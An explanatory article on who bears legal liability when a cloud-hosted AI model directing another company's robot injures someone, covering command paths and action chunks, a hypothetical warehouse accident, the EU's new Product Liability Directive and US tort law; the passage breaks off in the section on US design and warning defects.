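# Who is responsible when a cloud-hosted AI model controls another company's machine and someone is hurt

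## How a cloud-hosted model moves a machine that belongs to someone else

A company can run an AI model in a data centre and sell access to it over the internet. A customer's warehouse robot, for example, can send camera images to the model and receive instructions a moment later. A model that customers use this way is called a *hosted model*. Hosted models can also control vehicles, medical devices and industrial equipment. To *actuate* a machine is to make it act, for example by moving, heating, opening or delivering a dose.

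When a machine controlled by a cloud-hosted model injures someone, the company whose model controlled it may never have seen the machine, the building or the person. Who pays depends partly on local law and partly on the companies' contracts. In practice, it also depends a good deal on what anyone can prove about the last few seconds before the injury.

Such a machine usually involves four companies. The *model provider* develops the model and offers it as a service. The *integrator* writes the software that connects the model to a particular device. The *device maker* builds and sells the robot, vehicle or other machine, and the *operator* runs it at its own site (the EU's AI Act calls the operator the "deployer"). The injured person often works for the operator and usually has no contract with the other three. One company can fill more than one role. Ultra, an American firm that appears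 again below, builds packing robots and connects them to another company's model, so it is both device maker and integrator. The model provider may also rent its computers from a cloud company.

### From camera image to motor

The chain of software and hardware from the model's output to the device's motors or valves is the *command path*. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 96 papers on the security and privacy of robots that run on large AI models, split the machine into stages and write each stage as a function. Sensors and vision software turn the surroundings into an observation *o*. A planning stage *G* takes a person's instruction *u* and the observations so far, and returns a plan *p*. A policy stage *Π* turns observation and plan into an action *a*. A control stage *K* then converts the action into motor commands *c* that the robot can physically carry out from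 its current position *x*. Without the time indices:

*p* = *G*(*u*, *o*),  *a* = *Π*(*o*, *p*),  *c* = *K*(*a*, *x*)

The notation helps because different companies can supply the parts it labels. A model that handles language and images typically supplies only *G*. A *vision-language-action model*, which takes in images and an instruction and outputs movements, supplies both *G* and *Π*. *K* usually stays on the robot.

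Google's developer guide *Robotics with streaming* gives an example of how a model's output reaches a robot. The integrator first gives the model a list of functions the robot can perform, each with a name and parameters. The sample program lists only "navigate", which takes the name of a waypoint. The program then opens a connection that lasts for the whole task and sends camera images over it, at most one per second. Images alone don't prompt the model to respond, so Google suggests a "heartbeat", in which the program sends the latest frame about once a second with a short text asking the model to inspect the scene and make a decision. If the model's output contains a function call, the integrator's program runs the matching function in the robot's SDK, the software kit that other programs use to control the robot. The robot drives to the waypoint, the program reports the result to the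 model, and the model produces its next call.

In Google's sample code, the function that is supposed to move the robot is a placeholder that prints the request and returns "success", whatever the request was. Developers replace it with their own code. Nothing between the model's output and the motors checks whether the waypoint is still valid or whether somebody is standing in the aisle, unless the integrator writes that check or the device maker has built one into the robot.

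### How much of the movement the model fixes

Installations differ in how directly the hosted model controls the machine. The model may write a plan or request and leave the movement to other software, pick a named skill or waypoint from a fixed list, or send the motor commands itself.

Google released Gemini Robotics ER 2 on 30 July 2026. According to its model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026), the model accepts text, images, video and audio, and outputs only text. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) calls it a "high-level brain" that plans the steps of a task and passes the motor work to another model or program, which the integrator has declared as a tool. Hansen and Xu tested it with a vision-language-action model moving a real robot, with one moving a simulated robot, and with a human operating the robot by remote control. A person can replace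 the motor software because ER 2 supplies the next step and leaves the detailed movements to whatever or whoever controls the robot.

Text control still has physical consequences, because the model also judges when a step is finished and whether to halt. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 sorted video frames into five levels of task progress with 57.4% accuracy. It identified the moment of a key event, such as when to stop pouring, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. A one-second error is tolerable when judging whether a rubbish bag is tied, but much too long when detecting a hand near a gripper. They also found that the model stopped a humanoid robot when a person came near and resumed once the area was clear. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes the same kind of behaviour in the company's robotics models as ongoing research and "not a guaranteed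 safety-rated system". An integrator who relied on this behaviour alone to protect people nearby would be going against the provider's own description.

Control by named skill is narrower. Boston Dynamics' *Tools for Your To Do List with Spot and Gemini Robotics* describes an experiment in which engineers gave a Gemini Robotics model a finite set of tools for controlling Spot, the company's four-legged robot. The model could have Spot go to a location, take a picture, identify an object, grasp it or put it down somewhere else. Each tool was a lightweight script that translated the model's request into calls to Spot's own software, which worked out the motion. The model can still send the robot to the wrong place or have it grasp the wrong thing, but it cannot invent a new arm movement. This restriction comes from the installation, not the model. The heartbeat prompt in Google's guide also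 includes a tool that takes free-form instructions, and with that tool available, the same model goes back to controlling in text.

A hosted model decides most when it controls the motors directly. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) dates this approach to July 2023, when Google announced RT-2, a large language model it had trained to generate robot actions directly. Google still develops such models, and *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the newest one in November 2026. Physical Intelligence, a start-up founded in 2024, builds them for robots that other companies make. Its models take camera images, an instruction in words and the robot's joint positions, and output motor commands for the next fraction of a second.

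Physical Intelligence usually downloaded each trained model to a graphics processor on the robot, but it used the cloud for robots without one. Modal (2026), the company that hosts those models, reports that the remote set-up added only 10 to 15 milliseconds of network delay on Physical Intelligence's own test robots. To achieve this, the two companies placed the servers in regions close to the robots and built the connection on a protocol called QUIC. Under TCP, the ordinary internet protocol, one late packet holds up everything behind it. Modal is describing its own product, and its figure is for a good connection to a nearby data centre. The delay may be quite different for another robot on a busy warehouse network.

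### Action chunks

Even with a fast connection, the model itself takes time to compute. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) gives the example of a robot that needs a new command every 20 milliseconds. π0, an early Physical Intelligence model, takes 76 milliseconds to generate actions on a good graphics card, before any network delay. The paper counts the delay in whole control steps as *d* = ⌊*δ*/Δ*t*⌋, where *δ* is the time the model needs, Δ*t* is the length of a step, and the brackets mean rounding down. Here ⌊76/20⌋ = 3, so three commands fall due while the model is still computing.

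The standard remedy is the *action chunk*, a short series of motor commands that the model produces all at once and the robot then carries out. In the simplest setup, the robot stops at the end of each chunk and waits for the next. In many systems, the robot instead continues with the old chunk while a server computes the new one. *FASTER* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a "policy server" runs the model and a "robot client" drives the motors.

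*Learning High-Frequency Continuous Action Chunks in Latent Space* (2026) describes a real robot controlled by a remote server. Each chunk holds 48 actions and covers 0.8 seconds. After 24 actions, the robot requests a new chunk and continues with the remaining 24, which gives the server 0.4 seconds to answer. The network took about 87 milliseconds of that on average, mostly to send the camera images. (Modal's much lower figure comes from a different system on a different network.) When the new chunk arrives, the robot discards the actions whose time has already passed and switches to the rest. If no new chunk arrives, the robot continues with the old one, and by the end of it is acting on a camera image that is 0.8 seconds old.

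A person can put a hand on a conveyor in 0.8 seconds. *VLASH* (2025) describes the general problem: the robot and its surroundings change before the robot carries out a chunk of actions, so it applies actions meant for one situation to another. Much recent research tries to smooth the transition between chunks. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025) introduces real-time chunking, which kept robots working at speed under significant delays, and several later methods build on it. These methods make the robot better at its job, but they probably also make a slow connection harder for a bystander to notice, since an arm that used to pause and stutter now keeps moving smoothly. The discussion of stopping the machine covers how delay affects stopping distance.

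With chunks, the robot also keeps some control even when the model sends motor commands. *Pixel* (2026) describes a mobile robot whose model can run on a laptop the robot carries or on a remote server. In both cases the robot assembles the observations, decodes the actions, manages the queue of waiting commands and runs its whole-body controller. So whoever wrote the queue decides what happens to a late command, whoever wrote the controller decides how fast the arm may go, and neither has to be the model provider.

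### Hosted models at work

In February 2026 Physical Intelligence (2026) published accounts of commercial use by two of its partners. Weave runs laundry-folding robots in a San Francisco laundromat and elsewhere, and has remote specialists who step in when a fold goes wrong. When Physical Intelligence added Weave's data to the early training of its π0.6 model, these interventions fell by 50% and missed grasps by 42%. Ultra, the packing-robot company, reported a full shift of packing customer orders in a warehouse at 96.4% autonomy, with a remote team handling the rest. If that figure is a share of working time, which is how Weave's chart measures autonomy, people were in charge for roughly 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift.

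Those 17 minutes add a second source of commands, a person at a screen somewhere else. If an arm jerks at the wrong moment, someone standing beside it can't tell whether it was following the model or that person. Ultra calls the helpers its own team, so in that case the remote person's commands come from the integrator.

Neither account establishes that the model was in the cloud. The February post does not specify where the partners' models ran, and at the time Physical Intelligence normally ran its models on a processor on board the robot. There is newer evidence for hosted control in the field. On 13 October 2026 the company opened a test version of a commercial-style developer interface, announced in *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026). Customers upload data from their robots, adapt a model on computers that the company manages, and run the result through a "hosted gateway". The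 announcement shows about twenty businesses, including Weave and Ultra, and an autonomous wheel loader that fills dump trucks in Utah with no operator inside. The company says that most of the applications ran in the cloud and that some had trouble with network connectivity, but it does not identify which ones. The business is also very young. *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the company had no revenue as of late October.

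With a hosted model, unlike ordinary machinery, the provider can also change the part that makes the decisions. Physical Intelligence presents this as an advantage because it can rapidly update the models behind the interface, but it does not make clear whether a customer's adapted model could change without the customer doing anything. Google's *Gemini Robotics ER* lists the previous model, ER 1.6, as deprecated on 31 August 2026, a month after ER 2 came out, and since shut down. Integrators had to put the new model's name into their code. An integrator who had spent half a year testing a robot with ER 1.6 now had a robot with a different planner and could no longer run ER 1.6 to compare the two.

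### A constructed accident

The following accident is hypothetical, and its numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic, but each part of it is technically ordinary.

A hosted model directs a robot arm in a warehouse in the European Union by sending it action chunks. One of the operator's workers reaches into the arm's work area, and the arm strikes the worker and breaks their wrist. The loss is €120,000.

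Three facts emerge afterwards. The model provider had changed the model two days before the accident. The integrator had raised the arm's speed limit from 250 to 1,000 millimetres per second. And the device maker had built the arm to accept commands that never expire, so that it carries out a command that arrives late as if it were fresh. (The research robot with the 48-action chunks discards outdated actions. This arm has no such check.)

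Any of the three could have made the difference, and it is hard to say which did. The old model might have produced a different movement from the same camera image, or the same one. An arm moving four times as fast carries sixteen times the kinetic energy, so at the lower speed limit a blow that broke a wrist might have left only a bruise. But the lower limit would not have kept the arm from moving towards the worker. Expiry matters only if the command that caused the injury was late, and checking that requires a record of when the model issued the command and when the arm acted on it.

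So each company can blame another. The provider can say that its model only put out numbers, and that others decided how fast and how late an arm may act on them. Providers prepare for this defence in advance. Google tells developers that they are responsible for keeping the robot's surroundings safe, and its limits on use go further. The integrator can reply that the system worked until the provider changed the model. The device maker can show that the arm followed its commands exactly, at a speed the integrator had set. The operator can say that it bought a working system and changed nothing.

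After an accident like this, blame may fall on no one, or on someone who had little control over the system. Andreas Matthias described the first problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He argued that we hold makers and users responsible for a machine because they can know and control what it will do, and that with machines that learn, nobody has enough of that control to be blamed fairly. Madeleine Clare Elish described the second in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver, but in her cases, which include the pilots of Air France flight 447, the nearest human takes the blame and the technology's reputation is protected. In the warehouse, the most obvious people to blame would be the worker who reached in, or a remote helper if one was watching. Matthias's argument fits the movement that the changed model produced, which the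 provider's own engineers may have been unable to predict. It fits the speed limit and the missing expiry poorly, because those were ordinary engineering decisions, and the people who made them could have foreseen the danger of a fast arm acting on an old command.

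## Whom an injured person can claim against in the European Union

Under European product liability law, the worker with the broken wrist has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless. The manufacturer then owes compensation however careful it was, a rule known as *strict liability*. Under this rule, the excuses the warehouse companies would make matter much less, as does Matthias's worry that nobody controls a learning machine well enough to deserve blame. The EU has had strict liability for products since 1985. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), from here on "the Directive", replaces the 1985 rules and extends strict liability to software.

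### Start date and national laws

The Directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original wording, "after 9 December", would have left products first sold on that day under neither the old directive nor the new one. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes the correction. A machine that reached the market earlier stays under the 1985 directive, which defined products as movable goods and electricity and left it unclear whether software counted on its own.

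A warehouse can easily have products under both sets of rules. An arm bought in 2024 falls under the old rules, while a model first connected in 2027 probably falls under the new ones. The date a product reached the market is harder to determine for a hosted model than for an arm, because the provider ships nothing and may put a new version on its servers every few months. In the constructed accident, the arm, the integrator's software and the model all reached the market after the start date.

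A directive requires member states to pass certain laws and does not bind companies directly. The states have until 9 December 2026 to pass the laws this one requires. By August, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with drafts, and five with no visible progress, including Spain and Portugal. Germany's parliament passed its act in October, and it applies from 9 December, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026). *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (Sveriges riksdag, 2026) gives 1 January 2027, shortly after the deadline, as the proposed starting date for Sweden's law. In Austria, the government had not yet sent parliament a bill on 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

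France may take much longer to adopt the new Directive. It took more than ten years to adopt the 1985 directive, and Michot and Kristensen (2026), in *The New EU Product Liability Reform*, expect significant delays again. In the meantime, they expect French courts to interpret the existing statute in light of the new Directive. That could help a worker a lot where the statute uses a vague word such as "product", but much less where it has no rule matching the Directive's.

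### Product, service or information

Software is a product under the Directive, however the customer receives it. The recitals, which explain the reasons for the Directive, expressly include software accessed through a cloud or rented as a service. They also treat anyone who develops software as its manufacturer. Schroeder, Weiler and colleagues (2026) conclude in *A New Landscape for EU Product Liability and Compliance* that the provider of an AI system will typically be strictly liable as a manufacturer.

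A model that runs on a server and answers requests is software by any ordinary meaning of the word, and the recital lists AI systems as just one example of software, alongside operating systems and firmware. A model provider could still make the weak argument that it isn't covered because the recital names providers of AI *systems*, while under the AI Act a model is only one part of a system.

The better objection is that a model supplies only information. The same recital excludes information from the definition of a product, so the contents of an e-book or a media file cannot be legally defective. The EU's Court of Justice ruled similarly under the old directive in 2021. An Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic skin reaction, but the court held that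 the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

A model that sends motor commands is unlike that newspaper, because nobody reads an action chunk and decides whether to follow it. The comparison seems to fit a model that answers a warehouse manager's question in text. The recitals describe software as capable of causing damage "through its execution", which fairly describes what happened to the wrist. The Directive also counts the digital files that drive lathes, drills and 3D printers as products. An action chunk isn't quite such a file, since it need not produce an object, but the reason for including those files applies equally to it.

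Models such as Gemini Robotics ER 2 fall in between, because they output text that other software turns into movement. Since that text goes to a program rather than a reader, a court would probably treat an error in it as faulty software rather than wrong advice. No court has yet been able to rule on this under the new Directive.

The provider of a defective model can be liable even if it sells the model as a service. The Directive does not generally cover services, but it does cover a *related service*, a digital service so closely connected to a product that the product could not perform one of its functions without it. The recitals give the example of a voice assistant that controls other devices. A hosted model that the arm needs in order to pick anything fits the definition closely. A related service counts as a *component* of the product if it is within the manufacturer's control, which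 includes cases where the arm's maker has agreed to the connection. The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the whole product.

Internet access is not a related service, so a telecoms company is not liable under the Directive if a lost packet causes an injury. It is less clear whether a cloud company that only rents out the computers is liable. The company did not develop the model, but the arm can't work without its computers.

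### When the device maker never agreed

The difference between a product and a service matters when somebody connects the model without the device maker's consent. The device maker is liable for a component if it integrated or connected the component itself, or if it authorised or consented to someone else doing so. Under the recitals, presenting someone else's service as part of the product counts as consent, but merely making a connection technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to forbid a connection does not.

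If a maker gives its arm an open programming interface and lists suggested models in the manual, it has not, on those facts alone, consented to any of them. If it sells the arm and the model as one package, it has consented. This gives device makers a reason to publish an interface without endorsing any model, which safety engineers probably would not want to encourage.

If the device maker did not consent to the model being used with its device, it is not liable for defects in the model. The worker can still claim against the model provider, but only if the model is a product in its own right. The provider would therefore benefit in this case if the model counted only as a service, but it probably doesn't, because the Directive treats hosted software as a product.

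The device maker also remains liable for its own arm. When assessing the arm's safety, a court must consider the foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with it. A company that sells an arm with a network interface can foresee that commands will arrive over a network and that some will be late.

In many installations, an integrator assembles the machine. If it sells a finished picking station, it is the station's manufacturer and is liable for defects in the arm and the model, which are components within its control. The integrator is therefore the easiest company for the injured worker to claim against, because the worker can claim that the station as a whole was defective without working out which part failed.

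The Directive normally doesn't cover an operator that bought a working system and changed nothing, but it does cover one that built the system itself, because its definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops or produces a product for their own use. Osborne Clarke's *Physical AI and strict liability* (2026) adds that an operator that puts its own name on a high-risk AI system, or substantially modifies one, can become its provider under the AI Act, and may then count as a manufacturer for liability purposes too.

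Many model providers are American, and suing one from Europe is slow and expensive. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the Directive also makes the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative liable. If there is neither, it makes the *fulfilment service provider* liable too, meaning a business that handles at least two of storing, packing, addressing and dispatching the product. If the worker can't identify any of these in the EU, each distributor becomes liable unless it identifies one, or its own supplier, within a month.

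Michot and Kristensen describe these rules as a cascade that leads the claimant to somebody in the EU. The cascade works better for physical goods than for cloud software, because nobody stores or dispatches a hosted model, and a provider that sells access directly from California to a Dutch warehouse may have no importer. An integrator that resells access to the model might count as its importer or distributor. If the integrator is European and is itself the manufacturer of the finished station, the worker has a European defendant anyway.

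### When a change makes a new manufacturer

A company that *substantially modifies* a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then sells it or puts it into service, becomes liable as a manufacturer of the modified product. Where product safety law defines a substantial modification, as it does for machinery (covered later with the duties to test), that definition applies. Otherwise, under the Directive, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee. It must also create a new hazard, change the nature of the hazard or increase the risk.

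The fallback test is useful for thinking about the warehouse, even if the machinery rules would take precedence there. Connecting a model to an arm that its maker sells as a general-purpose, programmable machine probably fails the first condition, because such an arm is meant to be controlled from outside. The connection would probably meet both conditions if the maker had designed the arm to repeat one movement behind a fence.

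Raising the speed limit certainly increases the risk, but whether the maker foresaw the change depends on the arm. If the maker's settings menu allows the speed the integrator chose, the maker has presumably assessed that speed, perhaps on the condition that nobody stands nearby. If the integrator bypassed a lock to set it, the maker can hardly have foreseen the change, and the integrator is now a manufacturer of the arm.

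A modifier can escape liability by proving that the defect lies in a part it did not change. The integrator could use this defence against a claim about the missing command expiry, since that defect was in the arm from the start, but not against a claim about speed. The original device maker stays liable for any defect the arm had when it left the factory.

The model update two days before the accident may also matter, because the recitals apply the same principles to software updates and to AI systems that change by continuing to learn. If such a change is substantial, the modified product counts as newly available from that moment. The ten-year period after which claims normally expire then starts again, and an old robot arm can come under the new rules.

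An update that only makes grasping a little more reliable is unlikely to count as a substantial change, but one that gives the arm new kinds of movement might. The provider is liable for a defect in the new version either way, because it changed its own software, which it controls. The classification matters more to the other companies. An integrator that built its picking station around a model which the provider may update at any time has consented to those updates and is responsible for their effect on the station, whereas a device maker that never consented is not.

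### What counts as a defect

A product has a *defect* if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that EU or national law requires. Courts judge that expectation by what the public at large is entitled to expect, not by what the injured person expected. They consider circumstances such as foreseeable use, the product's ability to keep learning after sale, and the other products people connect it to.

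It was foreseeable that a worker would reach into the arm's work area. The recitals give a very similar example of misuse that a manufacturer must expect: a machinery user who loses concentration. Warnings also cannot make an unsafe product safe. So Google's statement that developers are responsible for keeping the robot's surroundings safe would not by itself protect a provider from the injured worker's claim, although it might show how the provider expected people to use the model.

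The device maker would have some difficulty defending a claim here, because the recitals single out products that depend on the internet and fail to stay safe when the connection is lost. An arm whose commands never expire comes very close to that description, though the worker would still have to show that the command was late.

The defect in the model is the hardest to establish. Every model makes some mistakes, and the Directive gives no error rate below which a model is safe enough. Under the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour causes harm, even if nobody could have predicted it. But an unexpected movement does not necessarily mean the model is defective. A provider can reasonably argue that the public expects a motor-control model to be useful and the machine around it to keep people safe. A better version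 released the week after the accident would not on its own prove that the earlier one was defective.

### Proving it

The worker has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Almost all the evidence the worker needs is on the companies' computers. If the worker first presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence that it has. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who reads a document. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, for example by labelling the joint positions in the machine's logs.

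This disclosure rule applies only to defendants, and the Directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. A worker who sues only the device maker cannot use the rule to obtain the provider's records of which model version was running, which is a good reason to sue all three companies at once. The rule also covers only evidence that still exists, so a provider that routinely deletes its records after a week may have nothing left to disclose, unless other laws require logging.

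Next come the *presumptions*, facts that a court must accept unless the defendant disproves them. The court presumes a defect if

- the defendant fails to disclose evidence as ordered,
- the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of injury, or
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary or foreseeable use.

The safety requirement can come from the AI Act or the machinery rules, and it can be a duty to equip the product with logging. An example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle exploding in normal use. An arm striking a person might also qualify if the court considers the whole picking station. That argument is weaker against the device maker alone, because its arm moved exactly as commanded.

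Once the worker has established a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the injury if the injury is typically consistent with that defect. A broken wrist is typical of a robot arm that moves too fast, but it does not show whether a new model version behaved differently from the old one.

The worker can rely on a further presumption for that question. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the worker only has to show that a defect, or its causal role, is *likely*. The recitals mention machine learning as a source of such complexity and state that the claimant need not explain how the AI system works. For example, the worker might show that the arm had never entered that part of the work area before the update and did so repeatedly afterwards. If the provider had kept the old model and the camera images, it could rebut this by showing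 that the old model produces the same movement from those images.

The help will vary by country. Reed Smith found that the Finnish and Swedish drafts used a less demanding phrase than "excessive difficulties", which may conflict with the Directive's rule that states must neither exceed nor undercut its requirements. The law firm Covington (2025), whose survey of national drafts runs to August 2026, reports that Denmark would let courts order a company to compile new documents from its existing information. Finland would limit such orders to how a company presents existing evidence, and would not enforce them with fines.

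### The defences a provider loses by staying in control

A manufacturer's classic defence is that the product was fine when it left the factory and someone else made it defective later. The Directive keeps this defence, but a manufacturer cannot use it if the defect comes from software, an update, a related service or a substantial modification within its control, or from its failure to supply an update necessary for safety. A manufacturer that can still supply updates counts as in control.

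The old defence made sense because a manufacturer had no control over a toaster once it was in somebody's kitchen. The provider of a hosted model keeps control of it, so the warehouse provider cannot defend itself by saying that the model was safe on the day the integrator signed up. A court would also judge the model's safety as of the time of the accident, because the provider still controlled it then.

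A device maker could try to avoid this by giving up the ability to update its arms. The Directive does not require updates, but Osborne Clarke points out that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act obliges manufacturers to fix known vulnerabilities, so a maker can hardly stop supporting an arm once it is sold. Giving up updates would not help in the warehouse case anyway, because the arm accepted stale commands from its first day.

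Of the defences that remain, the one for component makers suits the provider best. They are not liable if the defect in the finished product is due to that product's design or to instructions its manufacturer gave them. The provider would argue that a fast arm with no command expiry is badly designed whatever model controls it, and it would have a strong case on the speed limit. Its case would be much weaker if the new model version sent the arm towards people when the old one had not.

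A company can also avoid liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This *development risk defence* is narrow. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, regardless of what the company itself knew, and it covers the whole period in which the company controlled the product. It is common knowledge that model outputs can go wrong in unfamiliar situations, so a provider would have to show that nobody could have discovered this particular defect, even by testing the update before release. States whose existing law excludes the defence may continue to exclude it. Covington reports that the Finnish draft does so, while Germany, the Netherlands and several others keep the defence.

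A liable company owes the worker the full sum even if someone else was also at fault, for example because the operator had removed a barrier or a hacker had delayed the commands. The worker's own fault can reduce the sum. If a court put a quarter of the blame on the worker for reaching in, the €120,000 would become €90,000.

The companies may agree among themselves on caps and on who bears which loss, but their contracts cannot remove or limit what they owe the injured person. The worker did not sign those contracts, and the rule would not protect injured people if companies could contract out of it. National law also cannot impose a cap like the €85 million one in Germany's old product liability law.

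### Who pays the €120,000

The Directive lets people claim for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, and for resulting costs such as treatment and lost income. National law determines whether the worker can also claim for pain. People can also claim for damage to their property unless they used it exclusively for work. The worker can therefore claim for a smashed phone that they also used at home, but the operator cannot claim for a bent conveyor or a day of lost business. Osborne Clarke confirms that an injured employee can claim even though the machine is purely commercial.

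An insurer may sue instead of the injured worker. In Germany, for instance, statutory accident insurance pays the medical costs and much of the lost income of someone injured at work, and the worker generally cannot sue the employer. The insurer then takes over the worker's claim for what it has paid, and the Directive allows it to bring that claim against the manufacturers.

If the court finds the provider, the integrator and the device maker all liable, with no deduction, they are *jointly and severally liable*. This means the worker can collect the whole €120,000 from whichever is easiest to reach, without waiting for the companies to settle whose part failed.

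The companies settle that argument afterwards through *recourse*, the right of the company that paid to recover part of the sum from the others. The Directive guarantees this right but gives no formula for dividing the sum, so the shares depend on national law and the companies' contracts. For example, the provider's share might be 50 percent, the integrator's 30 percent and the device maker's 20 percent. If the worker collects the full €120,000 from the device maker, the device maker can claim €60,000 from the provider and €36,000 from the integrator, and bears the remaining €24,000 itself.

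If the integrator is insolvent, the worker loses nothing, but somebody else has to absorb its €36,000. German law, for example, spreads a missing share over the remaining debtors. Divided between provider and device maker in the ratio of 50 to 20, it comes out like this:

| Company | Assumed share | Final cost | Final cost if the integrator is insolvent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | 50% | €60,000 | €85,714 |
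| Integrator | 30% | €36,000 | €0 |
| Device maker | 20% | €24,000 | €34,286 |

If a manufacturer builds a small company's software into its product and agrees by contract to waive recourse against that company, the waiver is binding. If the device maker had built in the integrator's software on those terms, it would bear the integrator's €36,000 as well as its own €24,000. Germany and Slovakia left this rule out of their drafts. Covington reports that the German government thought it unnecessary because contract law already allows such waivers.

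The company that compensated the worker may have more difficulty recovering the money than the worker had claiming it. As worded, the Directive's disclosure rule and presumptions help a person who claims compensation for damage from a defective product, but it is unclear whether they help one company recover money from another. A court could order the device maker to pay on a presumption, and the device maker could then have to prove that the provider's new model version sent the arm the wrong way. Without a right to see the provider's records, it may never recover the €60,000.

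### What is left to fault-based law

Some claims remain outside strict liability. It covers damage to the worker's phone but not to the operator's conveyor, and an operator that only ran the system is usually not a manufacturer. A mistake by a remote helper who took over the arm is easier to describe as a person's carelessness than as a product defect. National law on fault applies to all of these claims. According to Osborne Clarke, the claimant must then, in principle, prove a duty, a breach of it, fault, damage and causation.

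The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such claims easier. It would have given claimants better access to evidence and a rebuttable presumption that the defendant's fault caused the harm, but they would still have had to show the fault itself. The Commission dropped the proposal in February 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement between the Parliament and the member states.

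*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a split in the European Parliament over reviving the proposal and quotes a Green member: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." But the new Directive now treats AI software as a product, just like a phone charger.

There are better reasons to see a gap. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist member of the Parliament, about the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the chain of companies behind an AI system. Jahangir also raises harm during testing, before commercial release. This is a weakness of the Directive, because a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that it had neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. The Directive also provides no compensation for discrimination,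 breaches of privacy or purely financial loss on their own, which are the harms that AI without a body is most likely to cause.

By contrast, Kosma Złotowski, a Polish conservative member of the European Parliament, called the proposal premature and unnecessary in a draft opinion shortly before the Commission dropped it. The argument for this view is that the new Directive already covers software, makes proof easier and applies to most physical injuries, and that nobody knows yet how courts will use it. National law can also help claimants. Michot and Kristensen note that German courts often presume a manufacturer's negligence, but they consider it unsettled whether this separate claim survives alongside the new Directive.

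The opponents of a second directive are mostly right about the warehouse worker, who has strict claims against three companies and little need to prove fault. A visitor is worse off when claiming against the operator, for example for switching off a light curtain that should have stopped the arm. The visitor has to prove what the operator did wrong from records the operator keeps, without the Directive's presumptions or its right to disclosure.

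## Whom an injured person can sue in the United States

If the arm had broken the worker's wrist in an American warehouse, the worker's claim would depend heavily on the state. State law, much of it made by judges, governs most injury claims in the US, and a worker who could recover most of their damages in one state could recover nothing in another. The US also has strict liability for defective products, but courts have not settled whether it covers software.

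### Workers' compensation

An employee injured at work normally claims first under *workers' compensation*, an insurance scheme. Regardless of who was at fault, it covers medical treatment and part of the lost wages, but not pain. In exchange, the employee usually loses the right to sue the employer. Texas, however, lets private employers stay out of the scheme, and employees can sue those that do for ordinary negligence. Many states also allow suits over deliberate injury, and Ohio presumes intent if an employer deliberately removed an equipment safety guard.

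An injured worker therefore usually cannot sue the operator, even though it ran the site. That bar does not protect the operator's suppliers, so a worker who wants more than the insurance pays has to sue the model provider, the integrator or the device maker. The insurer can then usually reclaim what it has paid from the money the worker wins. A visitor with the same injury could sue the operator as well.

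Whom the injured worker can sue also depends on who employs the remote helper. If the integrator does, it is responsible for the helper's mistakes. If the operator does, the helper is the injured worker's colleague, and most states also bar suits over a colleague's mistakes.

### Negligence

According to Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Yale Journal on Regulation, 2026), ordinary negligence is the only kind of injury liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. The worker must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach was a close enough cause of the injury to count legally. Under California's standard jury instruction, jurors decide what "a reasonably careful person" would have done in the defendant's situation.

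A jury can handle that question for the speed limit, because it can understand that an integrator quadrupled the speed of a robot arm near people and can ask what the integrator checked first.

A claim over the update is harder to prove. Suppose the provider released the new model without testing it around people. The worker must show that the failure to test caused the injury, meaning that a test would have revealed the problem and the provider would then have held the update back. Ramakrishnan points out that courts often relax this requirement. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may find that the negligence caused it. An untested update followed by an arm hitting someone fits that reasoning well.

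Ramakrishnan wants courts to go further and let a plaintiff who proves that a model clearly malfunctioned reach the jury without any other evidence of carelessness. American courts already allow something similar for accidents that ordinarily happen only through negligence. One reason for the proposal is that many experts who could testify against a developer used to work for one, may still own its shares, or depend on it for access to models. The proposal would help most when a chatbot urges someone to kill themselves, because the transcript makes the malfunction obvious. A worker whose wrist was broken by a machine moving at 1,000 millimetres per second would still have to argue that the model itself had malfunctioned, because the same movement might have been harmless at 250.

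### Defects in design and warnings

American product liability law recognises three kinds of defect: manufacturing, design and warning defects. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a badly soldered sensor. A hosted model would rarely have one, because its customers usually share the same version, so design and warning defects matter more here.

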